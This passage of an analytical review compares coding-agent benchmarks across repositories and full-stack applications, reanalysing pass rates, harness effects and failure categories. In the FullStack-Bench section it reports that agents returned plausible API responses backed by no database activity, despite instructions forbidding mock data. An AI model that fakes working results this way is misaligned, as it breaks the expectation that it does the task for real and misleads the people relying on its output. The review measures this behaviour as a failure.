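Both models did better when they had to change only one side, GPT-6.1 Sol by 6 points and DeepSeek by 9. Chen and colleagues conclude from this that joint development is harder for reasons beyond the number of repositories. But task size alone could explain these gaps, so the fourth column, which is not in their paper, gives the pass rate expected if success on each side were independent. For GPT-6.1 Sol this baseline is 0.6455 × 0.6455, or about 42%, and the model passed 58% of the joint tasks. DeepSeek also beat its baseline, by 14 points.

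The joint tasks therefore went better than two independent halves would. But squaring an average ignores differences between tasks, so this result doesn't show that combining the halves makes them easier. Suppose an agent passes each half 98% of the time on 60% of the tasks, and 14% of the time on the other 40%. Its average on the halves is 64.4%. Multiplying the two pass rates within each task before averaging gives a joint baseline of 58.4%. These figures nearly match GPT-6.1 Sol's two scores, even though combining the halves adds no difficulty in this example.

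The example also doesn't prove that the real tasks behave this way. A better check would count the tasks on which a model passed both single-side versions. Because the two versions run separately, this count gives a baseline that already accounts for some tasks being harder than others. Chen and colleagues report only averages, but these limit the possible range of the count. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 213 of the 330 single-side tasks, so it passed both halves of between 48 and 106 of the 165 original tasks. In its joint runs, it solved between 94 and 100 of the same 165, depending on how many of its 100 successes were on the six larger tasks. If it passed both halves of 106 tasks, it solved 6 to 12 fewer when it had to make the changes together, a drop of at most about 7 points. If it passed both halves of fewer than 94, the results show no added difficulty from making the changes together.

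The six larger tasks also make the original comparison inexact, because the joint scores cover all 171 tasks and the single-side scores cover only 165. If both scores covered the same tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's gap could be anywhere from 3.9 to 7.6 points and DeepSeek's from 7.3 to 10.9.

More seriously, Chen and colleagues do not say whether the repository that the agent doesn't have to change already contains its half of the fix. In the joint-necessity test, the original target tests fail whenever either repository lacks its patch, so if the single-side tasks use those tests, the other repository must already have its patch. An agent working on Higress could then open oauth2-proxy, see that it supplies a list of cookies, and write code to match. In a joint run, the agent would have to settle on that format itself.

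If the other repository is in its original state instead, the single-side tasks must use narrower tests that can't confirm that the two finished halves work together. In both cases, a single-side task probably requires less of the agent than the same half does within a joint task. Some of the 6- and 9-point gaps may come from that difference rather than from coordinating two changes.

Joint runs may hold up well partly because an agent that works on both sides in one run can read the repositories once and use what it learns for both changes. This would also explain why one joint run takes fewer steps than two single-side runs combined. GPT-6.1 Sol takes 33 steps for the joint run, compared with about 37 for the two single-side runs, and DeepSeek takes 153, compared with 254.

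### The comparison with DeepSWE

Chen and colleagues also compare GPT-6.1 Sol's 58.48% with its reported 75.2% on DeepSWE, and suggest that the gap reflects the difficulty of working across repositories. This is unconvincing because the two benchmarks differ in too many other ways. DeepSWE's tasks are new, while CrossSWE's come from public development history. CrossSWE covers 13 languages, whereas 103 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks are in Python, TypeScript or Go, according to the breakdown in *MemTrace* (2026). CrossSWE also has many large patches, and Chen and colleagues did not run DeepSWE in their own harness.

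For both models, more than half of the drop from DeepSWE appears on the single-side tasks, so joint changes could account for only the rest. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 64.55% on the single-side tasks, about 11 points below its DeepSWE score, and fell another 6 points on tasks that need changes in both repositories. DeepSeek, which Reflection AI lists at 74.2% on DeepSWE, fell about 12 points on the single-side tasks and another 9 on the joint ones.

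### Why attempts failed

Chen and colleagues read through failed attempts and assigned each one a main cause from five categories:

- **Cross-repository inconsistency:** the repositories end up with incompatible interfaces, protocols or files, or no longer compile together.
- **Incomplete implementation:** the agent leaves out some of the required functionality.
- **Compatibility regression:** the change breaks something that used to work.
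- **Logic or state error:** the program's logic is wrong, or it mishandles stored state.
- **Boundary handling:** the code fails on edge cases or unusual inputs. The name refers to the limits of valid input, not to boundaries between repositories.

Inconsistency was the most common cause for every model. Its share was 44.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 41.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 40.7% for GLM and 29.2% for DeepSeek. Incomplete implementation was close behind for DeepSeek, at 25.0%. The paper's abstract gives only the GPT-6.1 Sol share, which reads there like a figure for the whole benchmark.

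These shares seem to describe only a sample of the failures. DeepSeek failed 81 tasks, but its four published shares (29.2%, 25.0%, 18.8% and 14.6%) correspond to whole numbers of attempts only if the total is 48. With 48 attempts, the 29.2% share has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so DeepSeek may differ less from the other models than it appears to.

Coordination may cause the agent to fail fewer tasks than the large share of inconsistency failures suggests. If 44.2% holds for all 71 of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures, inconsistency was the main cause of about 31, equal to 18 points of its score. Yet the model gained only 6 points when it had to change just one side. Many of those 31 attempts would probably have failed for some other reason. Agents may also make the same kind of mistake on single-side tasks, by writing a change that doesn't fit the other repository. Chen and colleagues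 do not report failure categories for the single-side runs, so it is unclear how often this happens.

### Repository boundaries and network boundaries

CrossSWE varies the number of repositories but not the number of containers. Even a client and a server that would normally run on different machines share one file system, so the agent can search both with a single command. The agent doesn't have to find another container's address or wait for it to become ready, and no users depend on the software while the agent works.

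In some tasks, code from both repositories may run in the same program. OAuth2 Proxy (2025) has a modified version of its code, packaged as a Go library, for plugins like the one in Higress. If the CrossSWE task uses this version, the plugin includes oauth2-proxy's code, and the cookies pass between the two without crossing a network. A compiler could then catch some mismatches before any test runs, such as one side supplying a list when the other expects a single piece of text. The shop's frontend and API run as separate programs, so a compiler wouldn't catch such mismatches between them.

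## WideSWE: one run across repositories against one run for each

CrossSWE's published averages don't show how many tasks a model could solve one repository at a time, so it is hard to tell whether combining the halves of a task adds difficulty. WideSWE, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues released in September 2026, provides that number for one agent. They gave the agent the same requests both in a single run with every repository available and in separate runs with one repository each.

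### From linked pull requests to 120 tasks

Wang and colleagues started from the 200 GitHub organisations with the most stars and identified 103 active software ecosystems, or groups of repositories that support a common product or platform. Of roughly 1.73 million pull requests in these ecosystems, 109,233 (6.3%) linked to another repository in the same ecosystem. After manual review and attempts to build working test environments, only 192 tasks remained. The researchers kept all 60 bug fixes and chose 60 of the 132 features. The final 120 tasks come from 41 ecosystems, and 107 require changes in two repositories and 13 in three.

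Each task gives the agent one request and a workspace with the target repositories, which need changes, and up to 20 others from the same ecosystem as context. The median task has three context repositories, and 27 tasks have none. The agent may read and edit everything. It solves the task only if every target repository passes all of its fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. As in CrossSWE, the agent edits source code and does not have to keep a live system running while it works.

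In 96 of the tasks, one repository depends on something in another, such as an interface or a data schema. The other 24 require the same behaviour in several parallel projects, such as a company's Go, Python and Ruby libraries, where the Python change can work without the Ruby one. These 24 mostly test whether the agent finds every place to change, while the 96 also test whether it keeps the repositories compatible.

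### Tests that demanded too much

The hidden tests come from the developers' pull requests, and Wang and colleagues had to revise them in 88 of the 120 tasks. In 87 tasks, the tests required a detail that was not in the request, such as the name of a private helper function, a file path or the wording of an error message. In 16 tasks, they checked for functionality that nobody had requested. Fifteen tasks had both faults.

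One task adds an option for a random-number generator to TensorDict, a Python library, and the request requires a `TypeError` for unsupported values. The inherited test also required the error message to contain "generator must be", so the reviewers dropped that condition. In a task from the Nextcloud calendar, users had asked for separate default reminders for timed and all-day events. The developers also added three new preset reminder times and tested for them. The reviewers removed the checks on the presets and kept those on the requested settings.

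OpenAI had already found the first of these faults in 35.5% of the SWE-bench Verified problems it audited, and the second in 18.8%. After its later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI explained that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, not to define what every correct solution must do.

Such tests affect a larger share of tasks in a multi-repository benchmark, because one of them in any repository is enough to fail the whole task. If each repository independently had a 48% chance of containing one, they would affect about 73% of two-repository tasks (1 − 0.52²), which is close to the share that Wang and colleagues found. Without the revision, part of WideSWE's apparent difficulty would have come from its tests. The paper doesn't report scores on the unrevised tests, so the size of that part is unclear.

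In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) followed the opposite rule when they repaired a single-repository benchmark. They corrected the instructions to fit the hidden tests and discarded tasks whose tests were at fault. They reasoned that weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures. A second engineer then had to solve each rewritten task from the text alone. This rule can produce requests more detailed than a developer would normally write. WideSWE's rule keeps the wording close to the original issues but relies more on the reviewers' judgement. One researcher proposed each revision, two others had to agree, and the revised tests still had to reject the original code and accept the reference solution. Those last two checks would not catch a revised test loose enough to accept a half-correct solution.

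### Results for seven configurations

Wang and colleagues tested six models in Claude Code and also ran GPT-5.6-sol in Codex CLI.

| Model and harness | All tasks | Bug fixes | Features | Requests to the model per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Codex CLI | 42.50% | 41.67% | 43.33% | 86.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, Claude Code | 37.50% | 48.33% | 26.67% | 177.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 35.00% | 41.67% | 28.33% | 160.2 |
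| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Code | 32.50% | 33.33% | 31.67% | 134.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code | 26.67% | 38.33% | 15.00% | 160.2 |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 20.00% | 30.00% | 10.00% | 151.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Code | 10.83% | 21.67% | 0.00% | 146.1 |

The best score corresponds to 51 solved tasks and has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so its lead over Qwen could be due to chance. All six Claude Code configurations did worse on features than on bug fixes, and features generally need larger patches. Mixing programming languages had no consistent effect. All seven configurations did better on bug fixes that spanned several language families than on those within one, but there was no such pattern for features.

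The same models score far higher on single repositories. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues report 99.4% for Claude Opus 5, 95.5% for GPT-5.6-sol and 94.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The lower scores on WideSWE, between 11% and 43%, fit reading (a), that agents score lower on multi-service tasks, to the extent that a benchmark of repositories can test it. But WideSWE's tasks are also much bigger. Its median reference patch changes 13 files and 416 lines, whereas Chen and colleagues report that only 6% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks change more than ten files.

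Gemini's result bears on reading (c), that single-codebase scores predict other work poorly. Gemini scores less than a point below GPT-5.6-sol on the repaired Pro but 32 points below GPT-5.6-sol's Codex CLI score on WideSWE. The harness may explain some of this difference, because Gemini ran in mini-SWE-agent on Pro and in Claude Code on WideSWE. A harder single-codebase test would also have partly predicted the gap, since GPT-5.6-sol solves 82.4% of the 51 most difficult Pro tasks and Gemini solves 58.8%.

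### Missed changes, unfinished work and wrong edits

Partial success was common. GPT-5.6-sol in Codex CLI got at least one target repository completely right in 100 of the 120 tasks, almost twice the number it solved in full. In 48 of its 69 failures, one repository passed all its fail-to-pass tests while another did not.

To classify the failures, Wang and colleagues first looked at which target repositories the agent had changed. If it had made substantive code changes in all of them, they counted the attempt as a post-edit failure. Otherwise they read the record of the run to see whether the agent had missed a necessary change or had recognised it but not delivered it. Two researchers classified the attempts independently and agreed on 91.2% of them.

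| Model and harness | Failed tasks | Change missed | Recognised, not delivered | Edits made but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Codex CLI | 69 | 37.7% | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, Claude Code | 75 | 21.3% | 5.3% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 78 | 25.6% | 6.4% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Code | 81 | 30.9% | 1.2% | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code | 88 | 30.7% | 8.0% | 61.4% |
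| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 96 | 30.2% | 9.4% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Code | 107 | 37.4% | 52.3% | 10.3% |

Gemini is the outlier. In one task, the client, Elastic Agent, had to compress its requests, and the server, Fleet Server, had to accept them. Gemini planned both changes and made 113 calls to read or search the code, but wrote neither change. Claude Opus 5 completed both in the same harness.

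For the other models, most failures came after the agent had edited every target repository. These include cases where the agent edited a repository but missed another necessary change in it. In a task for Sentry, an error-monitoring product, GPT-5.6-sol fixed the Python library's handling of web requests but overlooked the same fault in the library's support for Celery, a task queue. The attempt counts as an editing failure even though the agent missed a place to change. The "change missed" column therefore understates how often searching was the problem.

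Another Sentry task asks for one policy on when a program may continue a trace, the record of a request as it passes between services. The policy has to go into Sentry's Go, Python and Ruby libraries. GPT-5.6-sol in Codex CLI decided early on that "The target is the Go SDK" and later read the Python tracing code only as a reference for its work in Go. The Go library passed all 14 of its fail-to-pass tests, while Python passed none of 22 and Ruby none of 13. The three libraries did not have to exchange data with each other in a new format. The agent failed because it thought the request applied to only one of them.

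The failure in the Sentry/Symbolicator task is closer to what can go wrong between services. Symbolicator is a service that turns the unreadable names in crash reports back into the names that developers use. Another part of Sentry sends it requests, and the task adds information about a Java exception to those requests. With invented values, the required format and the agent's format differ like this:

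```
required:  "exception": {"type": "IllegalStateException", "module": "java.lang"}
agent's:   "exception": "IllegalStateException"
```

The agent made matching changes to the sender and the receiver, and its 18 local tests in Symbolicator passed. But one test helper left the new field at its default value, and the agent's added test supplied a plain string, so neither sent a structured exception. When the hidden tests sent one, Symbolicator reported receiving a map where it expected a string, and it passed only one of six fail-to-pass tests. The task's other two target repositories passed theirs.

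A test connecting the agent's sender to its receiver would not have caught this mistake, because both contained the same misreading. Exposing it required checking against the specification or a third program that already followed it. Wang and colleagues say that the task required structured information. If it had left the format open, a string would have been a reasonable design and the hidden tests would have been at fault.

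Matching code on both sides isn't always correct either. In a task about timeouts in gRPC, a system for calls between programs, the Java side had to stop sending zero as a timeout, while the Go side had to keep accepting zero from older clients. A run that applied both rules passed.

### Changing only the harness

GPT-5.6-sol scored ten points lower in Claude Code than in Codex CLI, although it made 55% more requests per task there. Converting the failure shares into counts shows that the model missed a necessary change in 26 tasks in Codex CLI and 25 in Claude Code, so it was no worse at finding the repositories that needed changes. But attempts that failed after the model had edited all of those repositories rose from 41 to 55, which more than accounts for the drop of 12 in solved tasks.

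A difference between two single runs can also be luck. To measure this, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks they took from SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching the harness also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. Most of the changes cancelled out, and no harness was consistently best.

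Luck alone is a less likely explanation for the gap on WideSWE. Even if 26 of the 120 tasks changed outcome, well above the rate Liu and Han saw in repeats, a net loss of 12 would mean 19 tasks lost and 7 gained. Chance produces a split that uneven only about 3% of the time. Liu and Han also found large effects for particular pairings of model and harness. For example, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one model and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with another.

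Other reports of harness effects vary just as much. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports scores of 52.1% and 57.8% for the same model in two different harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0. But Dan and colleagues found that, for three open-weight models, the harness explained only 0.3% of the variation in outcomes, while the model explained 2.7% and the task 32%.

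Claude Code may have put GPT-5.6-sol at a particular disadvantage. In Liu and Han's setup, Claude Code connected to Claude models through their native interface and to other companies' models through a compatibility layer. They found no general penalty from this layer, but they didn't test Codex CLI or any GPT model. If WideSWE used a similar layer, every model it ran in Claude Code except Claude Opus 5 would have used it.

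### The same requests in joint and separate runs

The paired experiment compared joint and separate runs of GPT-5.6-sol in Codex CLI. Wang and colleagues used the 89 tasks (29 bug fixes and all 60 features) whose prompts could stay identical in both settings. In the joint setting, the agent could see the whole workspace. In the separate setting, each target repository got its own run, in which the agent received the full request but could see only that repository, and the task succeeded only if all of its runs did.

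| | Tasks | Solved both ways | Joint only | Separate only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 29 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| Features | 60 | 15 | 11 | 4 | 30 |
| All | 89 | 24 | 12 | 8 | 45 |

Joint runs solved 36 tasks and separate runs solved 32. The two settings differed on 20 tasks, with joint runs solving 12 of them and separate runs the other 8. Chance could explain this split, because a fair coin tossed 20 times gives one at least this uneven about half the time.

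Running the agent separately on each repository raised the success rate on bug fixes from 34% to 45% but lowered it on features from 43% to 32%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a narrow view helps an agent focus on a bug, while a feature often depends on details in the other repository. This is plausible, but if the setting affected both kinds of task equally, chance would produce a contrast this strong about 11% of the time. They also warn against generalising from the contrast.

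An agent that works on one repository alone can miss information it needs from another, as happened in an Ansible task. One program had to query execution records that another program stores in a database. In the joint run, the agent read the second program's data model and used the correct table and its `started_at` column. In the separate run, it searched for the model, couldn't find it, and wrote a query with a different table and a column called `started`. The renamed column in the shop caused the same kind of mismatch.

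Separate runs also used about three times as many requests per task as joint runs, averaging 296.6 against 94.7. The 89 tasks required 191 separate runs, so each run averaged about 138 requests, more than a joint run used for an entire task. In CrossSWE, by contrast, Chen and colleagues kept both repositories in view during single-side runs, which took fewer steps than joint runs. Agents in WideSWE's separate runs may have spent many of their requests trying to reconstruct what they couldn't see.

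The clearest benefit of separate runs was in recovering work that the joint run had left out. Of the 73 target repositories that failed in joint runs, the agent had left 20 untouched, and separate runs solved 12 of these (60%). In the other 53, the agent had made edits that failed, and separate runs solved only five (9%). Those 53 were probably harder, since the agent had already tried and failed to change them. The untouched repositories seem about as hard as the average target repository, since separate runs solved 61% of all targets. This suggests that the joint runs missed them for reasons other than difficulty. In the task with the three Sentry libraries, separate runs completed all three.

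Part of this recovery comes from the experiment's design, because running the agent separately on each repository tells it where to work. A joint run that listed the target repositories would show how much of the benefit came from that information.

### What the independence baseline adds

The results for individual repositories make it possible to calculate the independence baseline from the earlier shop example. The calculation is not in the paper. The 89 tasks comprise 76 with two target repositories and 13 with three. In joint runs, 118 of the 191 targets passed, a rate of 61.8%. The baseline for whole tasks is therefore:

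(76 × 0.618² + 13 × 0.618³) / 89 ≈ 36%

The observed rate was 40%. In separate runs, 116 targets passed. The same calculation gives about 35% for those runs, and the observed rate was 36%. The observed rate was not below the calculated rate in either setting.

The baseline for joint runs takes its repository rates from the joint runs themselves, so if working on two repositories at once made the agent worse at both, the baseline would fall too. The separate runs avoid this problem. They also provide a count that was missing for CrossSWE, the number of tasks whose parts the agent could all solve separately. The agent did this for 32 tasks, and it solved 36 in joint runs. For this model and harness, the experiment gives no sign that joining the parts adds difficulty.

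The comparison doesn't rule out a penalty either. In the separate runs, the agent knew where to work and had a full allowance for each part, the same two advantages described for the shop ticket, so a fair baseline could be lower than 32. But it also couldn't see the other repositories, which could have made the parts harder than in the joint task and lowered the count.

Most of the gap between WideSWE and single-codebase scores appears even when each repository is scored separately. In Codex CLI, GPT-5.6-sol solves 95.5% of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro tasks but only 61% of WideSWE's target repositories in separate runs, a difference of 35 points. Requiring all of a task's repositories to pass lowers the rate by another 25 points, about the drop expected from multiplying the separate pass rates. Hiding the other side of an interface may contribute to the 35-point difference, as may larger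 patches, less detailed requests and a lower reasoning setting than the model had on Pro.

Only 13 tasks have a third repository, so there is little evidence on whether adding one makes tasks harder. In the main evaluation, GPT-5.6-sol in Codex CLI solved 46 of the 107 two-repository tasks (43%) and five of the 13 three-repository tasks (38%). With so few tasks, the true rate for three repositories could be anywhere from about 18% to 65%. The model passed slightly more of the individual repositories in three-repository tasks (67%) than in two-repository tasks (63%), but it had to get all three right to solve a task.

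The other six configurations also scored lower on the three-repository tasks. However, all 13 of those tasks are features, and all six configurations did worse on features in general, so the third repository may not be the cause.

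## ABC-Bench and FullStack-Bench: writing an application and getting its parts to run together

In CrossSWE and WideSWE, the agent edits source code and the evaluator runs it. Two benchmarks from early 2026 leave more of the work of running the code to the agent. *ABC-Bench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has agents complete a backend and, in many tasks, write the instructions for building and starting it. *FullStack-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces FullStack-Bench, in which agents build whole websites and the evaluator scores the frontend, backend and database separately. Among related benchmarks, FDE-Bench grades only deployment files, and APEX-SWE has agents connect existing business applications.

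### From source code to a running service

ABC-Bench has 224 tasks from 127 open-source repositories, in eight programming languages and 19 web frameworks (libraries that handle the routine parts of a web server). An agent based on GPT-5 built most of each task. It chose a group of related API addresses in a repository, wrote tests for them, got the application running in a container, and then replaced the code behind those addresses with placeholders. Yang and colleagues kept a task only if the tests passed on the original code and failed after the replacement. Human experts reviewed the results.

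One task uses a blogging application written in Java, from which the code for finding, listing, saving and deleting comments is missing. An attempt goes as follows:

1. The agent explores the repository from a container of its own. Among other things, it has to find the exact error message that the rest of the application expects when a comment does not exist.
2. It writes the missing code, including a rule that only a comment's author may delete it.
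3. It writes a Dockerfile. The prompt includes a sample, but the sample is for a Python program, so the agent has to work out what a Java program needs.
4. After the agent submits or runs out of turns, the evaluator builds an image from the Dockerfile and starts the application in a second container.
5. The evaluator sends HTTP requests from outside and checks the responses.

The agent has to write a Dockerfile in 92 of the tasks. In the other 132, the runtime is ready and the agent mainly writes code.

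ABC-Bench uses two containers, but only one holds any part of the application. The sample Dockerfile installs SQLite, a database that runs inside the application's process rather than as a separate service. ABC-Bench therefore tests whether an agent can get one service running, not whether it can get several to work together.

All the models tested date from 2025. With three attempts per task in the OpenHands harness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest pass rate at 63.2%, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 at 50.1% and GPT-5 at 49.4%. The small model Qwen3-8B had a pass rate of 8.3%.

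### Failures to start and failures of function

For the 92 tasks with a Dockerfile, Yang and colleagues measured how often the service built and started, and how often a service that had started then passed its functional tests. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attempts that succeeded at both. Combining this share with a model's overall score gives its pass rate on the 132 tasks with a ready-made runtime. For GPT-5, that rate is (0.494 × 224 − 0.326 × 92) / 132, or about 61%. The last two columns below are not in the paper and assume that all the published rates come from the same attempts.

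| Model | Built and started | Passed tests once started | Both | Ready-made runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3% | 80.3% | 62% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.3% | 88.4% | 43% | 55% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 61.6% | 66.0% | 41% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 39.3% | 82.9% | 33% | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.7% | 81.8% | 14% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.2% | 35.3% | 7% | 10% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that environment configuration is the main bottleneck and hides how well some models write code. GPT-5's results fit this conclusion. It failed to produce a running service in six attempts out of ten and scored almost twice as high when it didn't have to write a Dockerfile. DeepSeek-V3.2 shows the same pattern, less strongly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about equally well on both kinds of task, so configuration had little effect on its score. Qwen3-Coder-480B passed fewer than half of the tasks even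 with a ready-made runtime, which suggests its code was the larger problem.

However, the functional pass rates cover only the services that started. Of the services Qwen3-8B started, 82% passed the tests, about the same share as for GPT-5, but it solved only about 5% of the tasks with a ready-made runtime. The few services it could start were probably the easy ones. For the same reason, GPT-5 would probably have scored below 83% on the 92 tasks even with working Dockerfiles. Its 61% on the tasks with a ready-made runtime is a better estimate, although those are different tasks.

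A syntax error in the agent's new code can make the build fail even with a perfect Dockerfile, so a failure to start doesn't always come from the environment. Among GPT-5's failures, Yang and colleagues counted 30 syntax errors in code or configuration files, 30 logic errors, 19 missing files or folders, 16 missing dependencies and 8 compilation errors. Qwen3-8B had 76 failures from missing files or folders, four times as many as GPT-5.

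The prompt also affected how often agents got their services running. When Yang and colleagues removed the sample Dockerfile and its accompanying notes, DeepSeek-V3.2's overall score fell from 50.1% to 42.0%. If the whole drop came from the 92 tasks that had included the sample, the pass rate on those tasks roughly halved, falling by about 20 points. The harness made an even larger difference to GPT-5, which scored 49.4% in OpenHands, 34.5% in Claude Code and 18.2% in mini-SWE-agent. That 31-point range is three times the gap between harnesses on WideSWE.

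The best test of how much configuration adds to a task's difficulty would be to run the same 92 tasks with and without a working Dockerfile. The files needed for this exist, because the builders made working container files for every task before removing them from these 92.

### What newer models get wrong

Later benchmarks suggest that the strongest models now rarely fail to start an ordinary web application. In *Vibe Code Bench*, from March 2026, every application built by the top five of 16 models started, while 14.0% of those from the bottom five did not. This benchmark gives agents help that ABC-Bench doesn't. Its prompt prescribes the main technologies and gives detailed guidance on Docker networking, and agents control their own containers. When applications started but failed a test, the most common reason was a missing feature (46.7%), followed by faults in sign-up, login or user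 roles (20.4%).

Less standardised software is still hard to set up. *DeployBench* (2026) has agents install and run research papers' code, which sometimes has outdated dependencies. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 51.0% of the benchmark's 51 tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 27.5%.

A service can also start successfully and still behave incorrectly. In *BackendForge*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked newer models to write a complete Python backend from a written specification and a formal description of its API. The evaluator builds the service and tests it only through HTTP requests, and a single failed test fails the task. With the initial 7,250 tests for 56 tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 55.4% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 58.9%. After Guo and colleagues added 640 tests, GPT-5.5's score fell to 28.6% and Claude Opus 4.7's to 17.9%.

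The extra tests came from a search for faults in the benchmark's own reference services. One agent proposed tests that a reference service failed, and another rejected any test that the specification didn't support. A third agent repaired the service, which then had to pass the new test and all the earlier ones. Many of the added tests check who may see or change data, whether the service rejects bad input, and whether one change has the right effects elsewhere in the data. Missing addresses and syntax errors were not the main cause of failure.

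Most BackendForge tasks involve just one service (five also require calls to a simulated calendar, delivery or payment service), yet GPT-5.5 failed more than 70% of them. The independence baseline accounts for much of this failure rate. An agent with an independent 99% chance of passing each test would complete a task with 141 tests, the average number, only about 24% of the time.

### Following a click to the database

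To build FullStack-Bench, Lu and colleagues took 101 short website descriptions and 647 frontend tests from an earlier benchmark and added 604 backend tests and 389 database tests. The agent writes a frontend and a backend that stores its data in PostgreSQL, so three programs have to work together. The backend reaches the database at `localhost`, as if all three ran on one machine, so the agent doesn't have to work out addresses between containers.

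The earlier benchmark tested only what a visitor could see. A website can pass such a test with no working backend at all. Lu and colleagues describe a generated site that accepts a form and displays a success message, although nothing processes or stores the data. To catch this, they record what reaches the database while the test runs. In an invented example, a visitor fills in a contact form and clicks "Send", with this result:

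```
page:          "Thank you, your message has been sent."
database log:  INSERT INTO messages (email, body)
               VALUES ('ana@example.com', 'Hello')
```

A model that controls a browser performs the click and judges what appears on the page. It then judges whether the log entries from that session match what the action required. If the `INSERT` line were missing, the page would look the same but the test would fail.

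In the backend tests, a second model looks up the site's API addresses, sends requests without using a browser, and judges the responses. The evaluator again checks the database log. For the database tests, the model sees the column names and first five rows of every table and decides whether the database holds the kind of data the site needs. This check concerns structure, so it can pass even if the frontend never uses the tables.

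Human reviewers checked 200 verdicts of each kind and found 90.5% of the frontend verdicts, 94.0% of the backend verdicts and 97.5% of the database verdicts correct.

### Scores by layer

Lu and colleagues ran Qwen3-Coder-480B, a model from July 2025, in six harnesses, including their own, FullStack-Dev. They scored the frontend and backend tests twice, once with the log check and once without.

| Harness | Frontend, page only | Frontend, with log | Backend, response only | Backend, with log | Database |
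|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FullStack-Dev | 67.8% | 64.7% | 83.4% | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| WebGen-Agent | 61.4% | 56.0% | 67.2% | 39.6% | 62.0% |
| OpenHands | 45.1% | 40.4% | 64.9% | 35.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen-Code | 39.9% | 36.2% | 59.3% | 25.8% | 68.4% |
| TDDev | 23.3% | 21.8% | 41.2% | 10.8% | 28.5% |
| Bolt.diy | 22.8% | 20.3% | 35.9% | 12.7% | 13.6% |

The log check lowered the frontend scores by only 1.5 to 5.4 points, less than might be expected if most working pages had no functioning backend. Some frontend tests, such as those for the colour theme, need no database, so the check must have lowered scores more on the tests that do. The judging model's errors also make such small differences uncertain.

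The log check lowered backend scores much more than frontend scores. It removed between 23 and 34 points in every harness except FullStack-Dev. With OpenHands, almost half of the backend tests that passed on the response alone had no valid database activity behind them. An API endpoint would accept a request and return a plausible answer, but the data did not come from the database. Agents did this even though their instructions forbade mock data and required every data operation to use PostgreSQL.

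OpenHands's results also show that testing only one layer can make a website seem more complete than it is. It scored 72.5% on the database tests, so the tables were often in place, but only 35.8% on the backend tests with the log check, which measure whether the website uses those tables.

In a sample of failures from all six harnesses, the most common backend failure was a fake response with no database activity (34.3%), followed by a required function that the agent hadn't written (33.3%). In another 19.7% of backend failures, the backend could not connect to the database correctly, and in 12.7% it didn't start. On the frontend, unimplemented functions (29.7%) and page elements that did not respond (23.7%) were far more common than failures to fetch data from the backend (9.7%).

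With the log check, the same model's backend score rose from 35.8% in OpenHands to 77.8% in FullStack-Dev. FullStack-Dev divides the work between planning, backend and frontend agents, and has a tool that starts the backend, sends it a request and returns both the response and the console output. Without the division into several agents, the score fell to 61.4%, and without the backend tool it fell to 57.9%. An agent seems less likely to leave its backend unfinished when it can easily run it and see the output.

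Feedback from the browser helps too. *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer form of this approach on 20 web applications. Its tool turns the requirements into tests, clicks through the running application and reports each failure to the agent for repair. With sufficiently capable models, this raised accuracy by 15.5 to 23.7 percentage points. But a browser test can miss the fault that FullStack-Bench tests for. For example, a test that checks whether a new product appears on the homepage will pass even if the product is only in the backend's memory and not in the database.

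The scores with and without the log check come from the same websites and tests, so they are good evidence that looking at one layer overstates how much of an application works. But only the grading differs between them, not the task, so they can't show whether the agents would have done better writing each website as a single program. Lu and colleagues also average over individual tests, so we can't tell from their scores how many websites worked in all three layers.

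### Unresponsive controls in VISTA

*VISTA* first appeared in May 2026, and its September revision includes much newer models. In its web tasks, agents receive the design of a multi-page application and deliver a frontend, backend and database in a Compose file. People marked every control in the designs, such as a button or text field, and noted what it should do. The evaluator finds each important control in the running application and tries it, for example by clicking a link and checking whether the right content appears.

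In an audit of 12 systems, 90.1% of the scored web applications had at least one control that did not respond. One such control is enough to put an application in that group, so the figure can be high even when few controls fail. The ten web designs have an average of 325 marked controls each, though not all of them count toward the score. If each control had an independent 1% chance of failing, about 90% of applications with 230 controls would have at least one failure. The automatic check also makes mistakes. It agreed with human reviewers in 88% of cases in a study of just 24 controls, and a few false alarms per application would be enough to produce a figure near 90%.

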